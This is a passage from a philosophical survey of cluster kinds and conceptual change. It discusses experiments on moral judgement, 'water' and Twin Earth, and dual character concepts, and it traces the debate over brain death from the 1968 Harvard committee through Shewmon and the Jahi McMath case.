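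His evidence came mainly from experiments on how people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Even preschool children draw the distinction, and researchers have found it in several cultures. In 1986 Larry Nucci reported asking Amish and Mennonite children whether working on Sundays or hitting someone would be acceptable if God had made no rule against it. Nearly all accepted working on Sundays, but more than 80% said that hitting someone would still be wrong. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders, unlike ten non-psychopathic offenders, treated moral rules and conventions much alike. Blair's result suggests that several of the features depend on a common ability. But Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found in 2012 that the overall psychopathy scores of 109 prisoners did not predict how well they could tell the two types of rule apart.

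Objectivity fits the cluster less well, and the standard experiments did not test for it. In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found that people usually thought someone must be mistaken in a disagreement about robbery or cheating, but often not in one about abortion or euthanasia. Kumar suggested that people were really doubting whether anyone could settle those disputes. This is possible, but the results could equally mean that objectivity is missing from many serious moral judgements.

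Kumar described a possible mechanism in other work. He argued that a moral judgement combines a belief, which may come from careful reasoning, with an emotion, which usually comes from quick intuition, and that the processes behind them influence each other. For example, a woman may read about pig farming and decide that it is wrong. After a while bacon disgusts her, and the disgust stops her from forgetting what she decided. This would explain why belief and emotion tend to stay together, but it does not obviously explain why people who think an act is seriously wrong also tend to think it is wrong everywhere.

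Earlier studies had mostly asked about events in schools. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged this evidence by asking adults about other harmful acts. People were much more willing to accept an officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened three hundred years ago than if it happened today. This suggests that people can think an act seriously wrong without thinking it wrong at all times. Kumar could answer that people thought conditions at sea had been different, and that a cluster kind can have exceptions, but the second answer becomes less convincing if exceptions are common.

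Stich argued more broadly that philosophers had failed to agree on a definition of moral judgement because they wrongly assumed it was a natural kind. On his view, the human mind has a general ability to learn and enforce norms, including those about table manners, food and murder. Moral judgements might then be a part of this larger kind that only some cultures mark off.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley argued in 2014 that nothing unifies moral judgements. They considered content, feeling, force, form, function and brain mechanisms, and found no feature that all moral judgements share and other judgements lack. In a 2011 brain-imaging study they co-authored, people judged stories about violence, dishonesty and disgusting sexual acts. Each type of story engaged a different network of brain regions. One region was active for every type of act that people judged wrong, but it was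 also active when they judged violent or dishonest acts not to be wrong.

These results would refute a theory on which moral judgement has a single essence in the brain. They are weaker evidence against a cluster theory, because different mechanisms can produce the same typical features. A cluster theory depends on whether findings about some moral judgements can be extended to others. If a drug makes people less willing to condemn violence, psychologists might expect it to affect people's views about lying too. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley thought that researchers should not assume this, and should study narrower groups of judgements. The four features support some predictions about how people think of wrongness, but give little reason to expect the drug to affect judgements about violence and lying in the same way.

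Kumar pointed out that even if moral judgements are a natural kind, moral properties may not be. For comparison, psychologists might discover that accusations of witchcraft have similar causes everywhere, and could then predict when the next one would come, even though nobody is a witch. Similarly, a traveller could use Kumar's four features to find out whether a community regards going bareheaded as a moral offence or as bad manners, but she would not learn from them whether going bareheaded is wrong.

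Kumar also thought his account explained why the two speakers in the Moral Twin Earth story disagree. Both think of wrongness as serious, general, objective and independent of authority, so they make the same type of judgement about the killing. This makes it easier to recognise their disagreement as moral, but does not settle which speaker is right.

### Whether cruelty and courage have a shape

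A man can be cruel to a child by shouting at her, refusing to speak to her, telling her the truth about her father or letting her hope that her father will come home. These acts have little in common physically, and each could be kind in other circumstances. Philosophers call an evaluative concept shapeless if nothing non-evaluative unites the things it applies to.

John McDowell argued for this possibility in 1981. He imagined an outsider who does not share, or even try to understand, a community's concerns. The outsider could watch its members call many acts cruel and still be unable to predict which new acts they would call cruel. Someone who understood why they care about cruelty could apply the word to new cases. If McDowell is right, people cannot use a list of non-evaluative properties to work out how to extend the word.

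Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that this would make evaluative words impossible to learn. Applied to "cruel", their argument runs as follows:

1. Two acts cannot differ in whether they are cruel unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way.
2. So one could in principle list every non-evaluative description of an act that makes it cruel.
3. People learn the word from a few examples and then apply it to new acts, often agreeing with one another.
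4. If the descriptions on the list had nothing in common, the examples would be no guide to the new acts.
5. So the descriptions must have something in common, even if nobody can say what it is.

A follower of McDowell can answer that the examples have cruelty in common, and that children learn to notice it as they learn to care about other people. But children first encounter cruelty through faces, voices and actions, so something in these must let them tell cruel acts from kind ones. The argument therefore makes it hard to believe that cruelty follows no pattern at all.

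The pattern need not be a homeostatic cluster. The word "weed" is easy to learn, but weeds are not a natural kind of plant. They are plants that grow where gardeners do not want them, so a botanist who examined only the plants might never discover what weeds have in common. If she also studied gardeners, she could learn to predict which plants people would call weeds. McDowell's outsider could presumably do the same for "cruel" by studying what the community cares about. The pattern behind "cruel" might include people's concerns as well as the acts. If those concerns changed, the pattern would not settle whether "cruel" should follow the old concerns or the new ones.

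In 2014 Pekka Väyrynen, who also defended Boyd against the Moral Twin Earth objection, argued that shapelessness may have little to do with evaluation. The standards for applying many ordinary words vary with context. A tall child may be shorter than a short adult, and a flat road is bumpier than a flat mirror. If "cruel" is like these words, the variety of cruel acts is only weak evidence that cruelty cannot be a natural property.

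There is some evidence that cruel behaviour forms part of a cluster. In a 1999 study, Arnold Arluke and colleagues compared 153 people whom a Massachusetts animal protection society had prosecuted for abusing animals with 153 of their neighbours. Of the abusers, 37% had a record of violent crime, compared with 7% of the neighbours, but 44% also had a record of property crime, compared with 11%. Cruelty to animals may therefore predict violence because both are signs of a general tendency to break the law. The study provides little evidence about legal cruelty, such as a husband's contempt for his wife.

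Courage raises the question of whether it matters which mechanism produces the behaviour. In 1983 David Cox and colleagues reported tests on British soldiers who defused bombs. Those with medals for gallantry kept a lower heart rate in a stressful task than comparable soldiers without medals. If courage is the ability to do dangerous work well, the decorated soldiers may have had more of it because danger affected them less. But a terrified soldier who does the same work is braver if courage means overcoming fear. An army should probably send the calm soldier, though people who want to honour courage may admire the terrified one more.

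The evidence supports a cluster to different degrees for these four concepts.

| Concept | Cluster found | Mechanism found | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Partly. Good feelings, relationships and success go together, but often only weakly | Some evidence that feelings and relationships support each other, but it varies from person to person | A network can sustain itself without being good for the person |
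| Moral judgement | Partly. People often think of moral wrongs as serious, general and independent of authority; objectivity fits less well | Kumar proposed that belief and emotion reinforce each other, which would explain only part of the cluster | Findings about one type of moral judgement may not extend to others |
| Cruelty | Abuse of animals goes with violence, but also with other crime | None specific to cruelty | What unites cruel acts may depend on people's concerns |
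| Courage | Little direct evidence | Calmness under stress may explain some brave acts | Calm and frightened people can do the same brave act for different reasons |

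## Experiments on how people apply kind terms and value terms, 1994 to 2026

Putnam's case for the model of water depends partly on his claim that speakers would stop calling a liquid "water" once they learned that its structure was different. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this claim by asking people about things whose appearance and inner structure do not match. They have run similar experiments on words such as "artist" and "mother", and have asked whether people from different cultures disagree when they use "wrong" differently.

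### Which liquids people call water

If people think that H2O is what makes a liquid water, they should believe that the liquids they call water contain more of it than other liquids. In *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), the psychologist Barbara Malt tested this prediction in four experiments with 159 undergraduates. The students estimated how much H2O various liquids contain. They put tea at 91% and salt water at 83%, though people call only the salt water "water". By their estimates, most liquids that people do not call water were mainly H2O. Students also rated how typical different sorts of water were. These ratings followed the importance of each sort in human life more closely than its estimated H2O content. Malt suggested that a liquid's use, location and source may also influence whether people consider it water.

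The linguist Barbara Abbott replied in 1997 that tea is water, and that people call it tea because the name tells a listener more. Similarly, a wedding guest pointing out the bride will not call her "that woman", even though the description is true. A related objection is that the typicality ratings need not show what people think decides membership in a category. People find 7 a more typical prime number than 2, for example, but they know that both are prime.

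Names can affect such results, as an Italian repetition of Malt's study illustrates. In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) first asked 17 people to name types of water. Four listed white spirit, a paint thinner whose Italian name, *acquaragia*, begins with the word for water.

The researchers then compared chemists with laypeople. In each group, 23 people estimated the H2O content of 47 sorts of water, and another 22 or 23 did the same for 47 other liquids. The average estimates were:

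| | Sorts of water | Other liquids |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% | 51% |
| Chemists | 96% | 68% |

The liquids not called water actually contained about 76% H2O on average. Even the chemists estimated that some of them contained a higher percentage of H2O than some kinds of water, so H2O content alone does not explain which liquids are called water.

Laypeople's typicality ratings for sorts of water correlated strongly with each sort's importance in human life (0.87), but not significantly with estimates of its H2O content. For chemists, importance alone explained 65% of the variation in typicality, and adding the H2O estimates raised this to 67%. In another task, chemists were more likely than laypeople to accept that ordinary sorts of water are "only partly water", but just as willing to call the same liquids types of water. Chemists seem to have both an everyday standard and a stricter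 one, which they use when asked about composition.

The groups were small, and the chemists had more education on average, so their training in chemistry may not explain every difference. All the liquids already had names, so the study cannot show what people would do with an unnamed liquid.

### Verdicts about Twin Earth

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) gave 600 people a story about a substance or animal that lacked the inner structure of gold, tigers or water. In some versions it looked and behaved exactly like the familiar kind, as the liquid on Twin Earth does, and in others it did not. The researchers took the lookalike stories from another philosopher's study to avoid favouring their own hypothesis.

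People chose one of three statements: the liquid is water, it is not water, or it is water in one sense but, if you think about what it really means to be water, in another sense "not truly water at all". The table gives the answers of the 391 people who passed two comprehension checks.

| Story | Yes in one sense, no in another | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Looks like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
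| Looks like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Does not look like water | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a minority gave Putnam's answer, a plain "no", about the lookalikes. But the two-sense answer also implies that structure matters. Counting both answers, 79% of people thought the lookalike was not water in at least one sense. The figure was also 79% for tigers, and it was 94% for gold. These results count against both the view that appearance alone decides whether something belongs to a kind and the view that structure alone does.

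Some people may have chosen the longer statement because they were unsure. In a second experiment, 182 people rated its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For the lookalikes, average agreement was 4.7 with the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.4 with the claim that there is a sense in which it truly does not. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

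Tobia and colleagues preferred to explain the results by saying that people have two standards for "water", one based on appearance and one on structure. They admitted that people might instead have a single standard and regard the liquid as a borderline case. To test this, they proposed asking whether people would say that a man who is 5 feet 11 inches is tall in one sense and not in another. If people say this about height, which has only one standard, then saying that the liquid is water in one sense and not in another is weaker evidence that they have two standards for water.

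These explanations have different implications for re-extension. If "water" has two standards, people should ask which one applies in a given situation. If it has a single graded standard, they should ask how similar the new liquid is to familiar water, and some cases will have no clear answer.

Tobia and colleagues also found that the setting affects whether people count the lookalikes as members of the kind. They divided 456 people into three groups. One group read about a university rule that students must have certain materials for a science test, another read about a town rule that residents need approval to use certain things, such as water for a home pool, and the third was given no setting. People were more willing to count the lookalikes under the town rule than under the university rule, though the setting explained only about 4% of the variation in their ratings. This difference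 makes sense if people consider what a rule is for. A child can drown in a pool of XYZ as easily as in one of H2O, but a chemistry student who receives XYZ will get the wrong results.

The researchers repeated the test with a more realistic case, salmon genetically modified to grow year-round. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly at four elite American universities, were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. This suggests that the effect does not come from carelessness or lack of education. However, the story included a report that the fish belonged to a different scientific category and that this did not matter for any other purpose, so participants who gave different answers in the two settings may have been following the report.

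Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon also thought that the meaning of kind terms changes with the conversation. In one of their studies, people read about the catoblepas, a beast that medieval writers described as having scales and a deadly gaze. No such animal exists, but the reports came from encounters with wildebeest. People tended to reject the statement that catoblepas exist, and to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest. The first answer fits the theory that a word refers to whatever matches its description, and the second fits the theory that its causal history determines what it refers to. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon concluded that both theories are right, in different settings. But people who think the word refers to wildebeest may still find it odd to say that catoblepas exist when most of what they have just read about them is false.

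Other experiments gave conflicting results about how much appearance counts. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, described three experiments in which people relied on both appearance and deep structure. The more a new sample resembled familiar ones, the more willing people were to include it. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), by Haukioja, Jylkkä and others, reported a different result. In this study, 600 people read about new samples that looked like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure. The researchers used three types of question to find out whether people counted each sample as a member of the kind. The answers did not fit the view that natural kind terms have two extensions, and were consistent with deep structure being the only criterion.

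Similar stories produced different results, so people's answers probably depend a good deal on how researchers ask. Other studies suggest that the answers also depend on who is responding. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a study in which Edouard Machery and colleagues gave people in ten countries a story about a water lookalike and another about lemons that became like oranges after an explosion. Indonesian and Indian participants relied on inner essence less than Americans did in the water story, but more in the lemon story. More educated people tended to rely on it more, especially in the water story. So it would be risky to predict how a community will re-extend one word from how it treats another.

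None of these studies directly tests Boyd's account, because they contrast appearance with structure and provide little evidence about what keeps properties together. Graded judgements fit a cluster kind, but they also fit the simpler view that people go by overall similarity. A better test would describe two things with the same visible properties that differ only in whether the usual mechanism maintains those properties.

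Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented social group, using general statements like "Boys like blue". Some children heard about biological properties and others about cultural ones. Children of all ages thought that the properties went together for a reason. Those aged four and five attributed this to group members' upbringing, while older children chose between upbringing and an inner essence, depending on the properties they had heard about. So children can think a group has a stable cluster of properties without assuming that the cause is inside each member. The study does not show whether they would count a newcomer as a member if the newcomer had the properties but a different upbringing.

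### When a thing meets the description but not the value

The two-sense answer about water came from earlier work on words that seem to have a value built into them. In 2013 Knobe, the psychologist Sandeep Prasada and Newman called the concepts behind these words dual character concepts. Such a concept has two standards for membership, a set of concrete features and the value that those features normally serve.

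In one example, a painter sells pictures for a living but has no interest in making anything of aesthetic value. People agreed that there is a sense in which he is an artist, but that ultimately he is not truly one. They gave the same sort of answer about a woman who looks after her children only because she wants others to see her as caring.

Conversely, a woman who has never worked in a laboratory lacks the usual features of a scientist, but people may say that she is a true scientist in a deeper sense if she tests all her beliefs against evidence and gives up those that fail. By contrast, "second cousin" has only one standard. Someone who shares great-grandparents with you in the right way is your second cousin, however little she cares about the family.

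Calling someone "not truly" a scientist also differs from calling her a bad one. A clumsy researcher who cares about the truth may be a bad scientist, while a skilled one who hides inconvenient results may not truly be a scientist.

People who say the woman is not truly a mother may only be criticising her. Tobia and colleagues rejected a similar suggestion, that one of the two senses is loose talk. They thought that people count the woman as literally a mother in one sense and literally not a mother in another. However, agreeing with a sentence that contains "truly" and "ultimately" does not prove that "mother" has a second literal meaning. The evidence would be stronger if people used "mother" in the second sense without such prompts.

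Newman and Knobe later used the water results to argue that value-based concepts are much more like natural kind concepts than they first appear. For both, people look for something deeper that explains the visible features. Water is clear and drinkable because of its structure, and a devoted artist makes paintings because she cares about beauty. But chemists can find out what water is made of, while critics who know everything about a painting can still disagree about which value art should serve.

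Experiments on happiness bring this work closer to the concept of well-being. Many psychologists define happiness by a person's feelings and satisfaction with life. In 2017 Jonathan Phillips, Knobe and others reported five studies in which people were less willing to call someone happy if that person lived a morally bad life, even when the story described the same good feelings. Academics who study happiness showed the same effect. The researchers found evidence against the explanation that people simply doubted a bad person could feel so good.

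These results help explain the appeal of Lang's example of the soldiers at My Lai, since most people are reluctant to call men who delight in killing happy. But the results concern how people use the word "happy", and do not show that cruelty makes the soldiers' lives go worse for them. Someone who thinks happiness consists of feelings can say that people let their disapproval affect a factual judgement, but then even experts make this mistake.

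### Three ways to extend "mother"

Since the 1980s, doctors have been able to help one woman give birth to a child who developed from another woman's egg. A third woman may then adopt and raise the child. Before the 1980s, the woman who provided the egg always gave birth as well, and usually raised the child.

If inner structure determines who the mother is, she is the first woman, because the child inherited her genes. On the cluster model, genes, pregnancy and upbringing usually go together but are split among the women here, so there may be no single answer, and it is best to describe what each woman shares with typical mothers. If the value determines who the mother is, she is whoever loves and looks after the child, which could be the third woman.

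The experiments on context suggest that people would switch between these answers. A doctor asking about inherited disease wants to know about the first woman, and a teacher with a sick pupil wants to phone the third. Using "mother" in both ways does no harm as long as everyone knows which is meant. Conflict arises when the women disagree about who should raise the child, because a court cannot give each of them the whole role.

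The value standard can also be a reason to change how people use a word. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) note that the philosopher Sally Haslanger draws on dual character concepts to explain how philosophers can criticise and improve existing concepts. For instance, adoptive parents might argue that a law that counts only birth mothers as mothers misses the point of having mothers. Their argument would appeal to something people already associate with the word "mother".

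### Whether people from different cultures disagree

Horgan and Timmons relied on their readers' sense that speakers on two planets disagree. In 2011 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues tested a related judgement. They asked students to imagine that someone stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. A classmate thinks this is wrong, and another person thinks it is permissible. The person who thinks it is permissible was either another student, a member of an isolated warrior society in the Amazon, or an alien whose species cares mainly about increasing the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

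The students rated how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. They tended to agree when both people came from their own culture, agreed less when one was the Amazonian, and on average disagreed when one was the alien. So these students were less willing to apply a single standard of right and wrong the more the speakers' ways of life differed.

In 2018 Justin Khoo and Knobe asked people whether two speakers disagreed and, separately, whether at least one of them had to be wrong. Earlier writers had often treated these as one question. When the speakers came from very different cultures, people were more willing to say that the speakers disagreed than that one of them had to be wrong.

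This result supports Horgan and Timmons's premise that people think the speakers disagree. It weakens the inference from disagreement to a shared referent, because people seem to think that two speakers can disagree even if both are right. So the evidence is compatible with our descendants' word "wrong" coming to refer to a different cluster while we still disagree with them.

The surveys are limited evidence about reference. Both speakers in the stories use the English word "wrong", so participants may have assumed that it means the same for both. The stories also describe cultures with different values, without specifying that different properties regulate their words. A participant who denies that the alien is mistaken may think that "wrong" means something else on his planet, or that it means the same but morality is relative, and the answers do not show which.

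### How far usage decides what a word refers to

A survey can show what most people say about a case, but they can be wrong. Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that, on Kripke and Putnam's view, facts that a competent speaker cannot grasp may help determine what her words refer to.

Usage still matters, because on Putnam's theory a kind term follows structure only if speakers intend it to. If people learned the chemistry of XYZ and kept calling it water, without thinking they had made a mistake or changed the word's meaning, this would be evidence that the word's reference had never depended on H2O alone. Boyd's account of epistemic access concerns usage over a longer period, so people's reactions to new evidence and their willingness to defer to experts are better evidence than a single answer about an imaginary planet.

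Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, argued that researchers should test theories of reference against how people use words, not against their intuitions about what words refer to. For instance, a researcher could show people an unfamiliar animal, tell them about its ancestry, and see what they call it when they describe it to a friend. Devitt and Porter also suggested that "water" may be ambiguous for chemists, who use it one way at work and another at home, but not for everyone else.

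Experiments on names give another reason for caution. Researchers have often tested theories of names with stories like Kripke's, in which Kurt Gödel stole his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. Kripke held that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief. Toorman and Haukioja tested this method in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* and concluded that people's answers had never measured what researchers thought they did. Some Twin Earth studies may have the same problem.

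Even reliable evidence that people apply a word differently would not show that they have different concepts. In *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, Cohnitz and Haukioja pointed out that it is far from clear what sort of variation would count against the view that the outside world partly determines these concepts. Two people who follow the same rule may give different answers because one knows less chemistry. Their answers would show that the model of water is wrong for one of them only if they knew the same facts and followed different rules.

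Value words raise a further difficulty because people sometimes use them in ways they later regret. A survey in 1800 might have found that most people did not count beating a horse as cruel. The result would have been good evidence of which rule they followed, but a reformer could still have asked them to look at the horse's suffering and reconsider. If they then called the beatings cruel, and said they should have done so all along, that would be better evidence of what they had meant by the word than their survey answers.

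## The concept of death after the ventilator, 1968 to 2026

In the 1950s doctors began to see patients whose hearts kept beating on a ventilator although their brains had permanently stopped working. Nobody had needed to say before whether a person in this state was alive. The answer affected whether doctors could switch off the ventilator, whether surgeons could remove the heart, and when the family could hold a funeral. Putnam tested the word "water" with an imaginary liquid, but these patients were real, and court cases, laws and medical records show how people came to call them dead.

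### Functions that used to fail together

Before ventilators, a dying person lost heartbeat, breathing and consciousness at nearly the same time, and the body soon began to decay. These losses came together because each organ depended on the others. The brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, drives the breathing that supplies the heart with oxygen, and the heart pumps the blood that keeps the brain alive. If the heart stopped, the brain died within minutes, and if an injury destroyed the brainstem, breathing stopped and the heart soon failed too. A doctor who could find no pulse could therefore infer the other losses. Being alive was a cluster in Boyd's sense, and the mechanism that held its properties together was homeostasis in the literal, physiological sense.

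A ventilator replaces one step in this circle by pushing air into the lungs whether or not the brainstem is working. The heart can then keep beating because it has its own pacemaker. *The Definition of Death*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a working heart and lungs could now coexist with brain damage that would previously have been fatal.

Such cases are rare. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024) reports that doctors determine fewer than 0.5% of American deaths, and about 2% of deaths in hospitals, by testing the brain. For almost everyone else, the properties in the old cluster still occur together. The ventilator therefore made only a small group of cases unclear, whereas the breakup of a whole cluster can make most cases unclear.

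### The Harvard committee and the 1981 Act

Surgeons first transplanted a human heart in December 1967, and people asked whether donors were dead before their hearts were removed. Early in 1968 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up a committee, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018).

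*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the report of an ad hoc committee of the Harvard Medical School, gives two reasons for a new criterion of death. The first is that patients with no hope of waking burdened their families and hospitals and occupied beds that others needed. The second is that outdated criteria could cause controversy when surgeons sought organs for transplantation. Both reasons concern practical needs rather than a discovery about death.

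The committee's tests were more like ordinary medical research, because whether patients who meet the criteria ever wake up is a factual question. The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no movement for at least an hour, no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator, and no reflexes in the eyes or throat. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity provided confirmation. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedatives as explanations for the results.

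Robert Truog, a Harvard ethicist, thought the Ad Hoc Committee had good grounds for saying that these patients would never wake up, but that this did not obviously make them dead. The committee itself advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, since otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was, "under the present strict, technical application of law, still alive." Yet it thought no new statute was necessary, because courts left the criteria of death to doctors. It therefore presented the change as a matter of medical fact while choosing the order of events to protect doctors from the law.

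Legal disputes followed, and the states began to pass their own statutes. As Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, recounts, bodies representing lawyers and doctors worked with a presidential commission on a model law, which they completed in 1980 and 1981. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead after either of two irreversible losses:

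- the loss of circulation and breathing
- the loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem

Every state accepted the Act's wording or its substance, according to the neurologist Ariane Lewis in *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer* (Scientific American).

### What the old word referred to

Hartry Field's idea of partial denotation, which Boyd borrowed, gives one way to decide whether the Act followed the old meaning of "dead" or changed it. In 1973 Field discussed what Newtonian physicists had meant by "mass". Relativity theory distinguishes two quantities, one that increases with an object's speed and one that does not. Newtonians said that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of the first quantity, and that an object's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true of the second. Field argued that nothing in their usage tied the word to one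 quantity alone, so it partially denoted both.

On Field's account, a sentence is true if it comes out true whichever of these quantities we take the word to denote, false if it comes out false either way, and otherwise neither. Later speakers refine the word when they use it for only some of the things it partially denoted before.

Now let C be the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, and B the irreversible loss of all brain function. If "dead" partially denoted both in 1940, the usage of that year gives these results:

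| Person | C | B | "This person is dead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that has been cold for hours | Yes | Yes | True |
| A patient in a coma who breathes unaided | No | No | False |
| A patient on a ventilator whose brain will never work again | No | Yes | Neither |

Several precise rules fit the first two rows. People could require C, B, or both, or accept either one. Philosophers call each such way of making a vague term precise a precisification. The Act accepts either loss, so it is not strictly a refinement in Field's sense, which would keep only C or only B. But it leaves the first two rows unchanged and changes the third from "neither" to "true".

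Someone could object that "dead" had denoted only C all along. The Ad Hoc Committee quoted a 1950 California ruling that death does not occur until the heart stops beating and breathing ends. It also described a 1958 Arkansas case in which a husband died at the scene of a car accident and his wife lay unconscious for seventeen days before she died. A petitioner argued that they had died at the same moment because neither had regained consciousness. The court rejected this argument and considered it beyond dispute that someone who is unconscious but breathing is not dead.

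If this objection is right, the committee gave the word a new meaning. But the Arkansas case supports the objection less than it seems to. If the wife was breathing unaided, her brainstem was still working, so she had neither C nor B. The judges' words favour C, but they had probably never had to consider someone with only one of the two losses. The committee thought that a missing heartbeat had been an adequate criterion because the brain always died soon afterwards, which suggests that its absence was only a sign of death. It also noted that people had once regarded the heart as the body's central organ, which suggests that the heart's stopping was death itself. The old usage supports both readings, as partial denotation predicts.

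### Long survival after brain death

The Uniform Determination of Death Act had a biological reason for counting the loss of all brain function as death. The brain was thought to make the body work as a single organism, so that a body without a working brain would soon fail even on a ventilator. In 1981 James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert defined death as the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole, and argued that the loss of all brain function was the right criterion. If they were right, doctors had discovered that patients on ventilators who had lost all brain function were dead.

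Early experience seemed to confirm this. Robert Schwab, a member of the Harvard committee, reported in 1968 on 90 patients who met his criteria, none of whom survived. But in 1998 the paediatric neurologist Alan Shewmon published a review of about 12,200 sources that found some 175 patients whose bodies survived at least a week after brain death. He had enough information to analyse 56. Their chance of survival halved every two or three months at first, but after a year it fell much more slowly, and one boy had survived more than fourteen years. Younger patients tended to survive longer, as did those whose injuries were confined to the brain. Some patients went home on ventilators.

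Shewmon was looking for long survivors, so his review cannot show how common they are. Doctors usually withdraw treatment or surgeons remove the organs within days, so most bodies have no chance to survive for long. Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues (2024), in *Taking the pulse of brain death*, mention the related criticism that brain death is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Shewmon also relied on other doctors' diagnoses and accepted a formal declaration of brain death even when the source did not describe every test. But even a few reliable cases refute the claim that a body must soon fail without its brain.

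Shewmon listed many things that brain-dead bodies do as a whole, such as fighting infections, healing wounds and growing. He also compared them with people whose spinal cords have been cut high in the neck. Such a person may be awake and talking, but her brain has lost most of its control over her body, much as if it had stopped working. If losing that control made a body a corpse, her body would be one too. Shewmon, who had once defended brain death, concluded that brain death could not count as death merely because the body had lost its unity.

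This result undermined the reason for the 1981 criterion without showing that the tests were unreliable. The case of Jahi McMath raised doubts about the tests themselves. Doctors in California declared the girl dead in 2013, and her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to brain death. *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* reports that her body survived for more than four years after officials issued a death certificate. It also gives Shewmon's opinion, based on examining her and watching many videos, that she had become minimally conscious before her heart stopped in June 2018. If he was right, the diagnosis was either mistaken or reversible, and it was incorrect under both versions of the criterion because both require a lasting loss.

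### Whether death needs a definition

Bernat and his colleagues had proposed first defining death, then finding a criterion that fits the definition, and then designing tests for the criterion. The philosopher and neurologist Winston Chiong argued in *Brain Death without Definitions* (2005) that the first step fails, because no definition matches everything people firmly believe about death.

Three definitions of death each face a counterexample. If death is the permanent loss of consciousness, a man in a permanent vegetative state is dead, though he breathes on his own and nobody would bury him. If it is the permanent loss of the heartbeat, a woman with an artificial heart could be dead while still conscious. If it is the loss of bodily unity, a headless body that machines kept working might still be alive. Chiong thought that these failures were to be expected because "death" is a fuzzy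 concept, and that people could accept brain death as a refinement of it.

This argument depends on only part of Boyd's theory, the claim that living things have typical features, none of which settles every case. Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance could support that claim without any mechanism. The mechanisms matter more to the history, because they explain why people could use "dead" for thousands of years without noticing that it was vague, and why the ventilator exposed the vagueness by replacing one link in the mechanism.

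Boyd's account does not settle the unclear cases. It gives some reason to deny that the ventilated patient is a typical living person, since a machine now does what the brainstem used to do. But someone paralysed by polio may also need a machine to breathe, and she is obviously alive because she can think and talk. The missing mechanism therefore matters much more in the first case than in the second. Boyd also held that making a vague kind term more precise usually makes the kind less natural, so on his view a precise law about death would need a practical justification.

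Opponents of Chiong's view think that death has a single nature, which people may still be trying to find. *What and When Is Death?*, a New Atlantis essay on a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, states, "There is only one death." Most members of the council kept the brain criterion but gave it a new basis. They argued that an organism stays alive by getting what it needs from its surroundings through its own work, and that someone who has lost both consciousness and the drive to breathe can no longer do this. Shewmon also thought that death had a single nature, but he concluded that these patients were alive.

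This view explains why Shewmon's evidence mattered so much. If people had simply stipulated that brain death is death, a brain-dead body's survival for fourteen years could not have counted against the claim. Bernat gave up his argument about bodily integration but continued to defend the brain criterion. A critic may conclude that the criterion never rested on that argument. Bernat could answer that chemists also kept the word "acid" while replacing their theories of acids.

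The greater difficulty is that people disagree about what dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main candidates are a human organism and a human person, though some philosophers propose an embodied mind. A biologist could learn everything about the boy who survived for years without knowing which of these "he" refers to. The view that death has one nature is therefore most plausible for organisms in general, such as oak trees and dogs. It is much less plausible that the same nature determines when a marriage ends or when surgeons may remove a heart.

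### LaPorte and Wilson on decision

Joseph LaPorte argued in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that cases of this sort are common even in science. He held that when scientists conclude that a kind has a certain essence, they have often made a vague word more precise by deciding which of the structures they discovered it will refer to. They may nevertheless think they have found out what the word meant all along.

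One of LaPorte's examples is jade, a word that covers two minerals. By his account, Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. They could tell the two stones apart and had a separate name for jadeite, but they came to accept it as a sort of jade. This is close to a real Twin Earth, since a lookalike with a different structure turned up after the word was already in use. Putnam's theory implies that the carvers should have said jadeite was not jade. LaPorte thought they could have given either answer without being mistaken.

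Mark Wilson argued in 1982 that the order in which people meet new cases can settle a word's extension. He imagined an isolated community that had never seen an aeroplane. If they first saw one flying, they might call it a bird, but if they first found one crashed in the jungle, they might call it a house and deny that it was a bird. Either way, they would believe they were using "bird" as they always had, and nothing in their earlier usage would show they were wrong.

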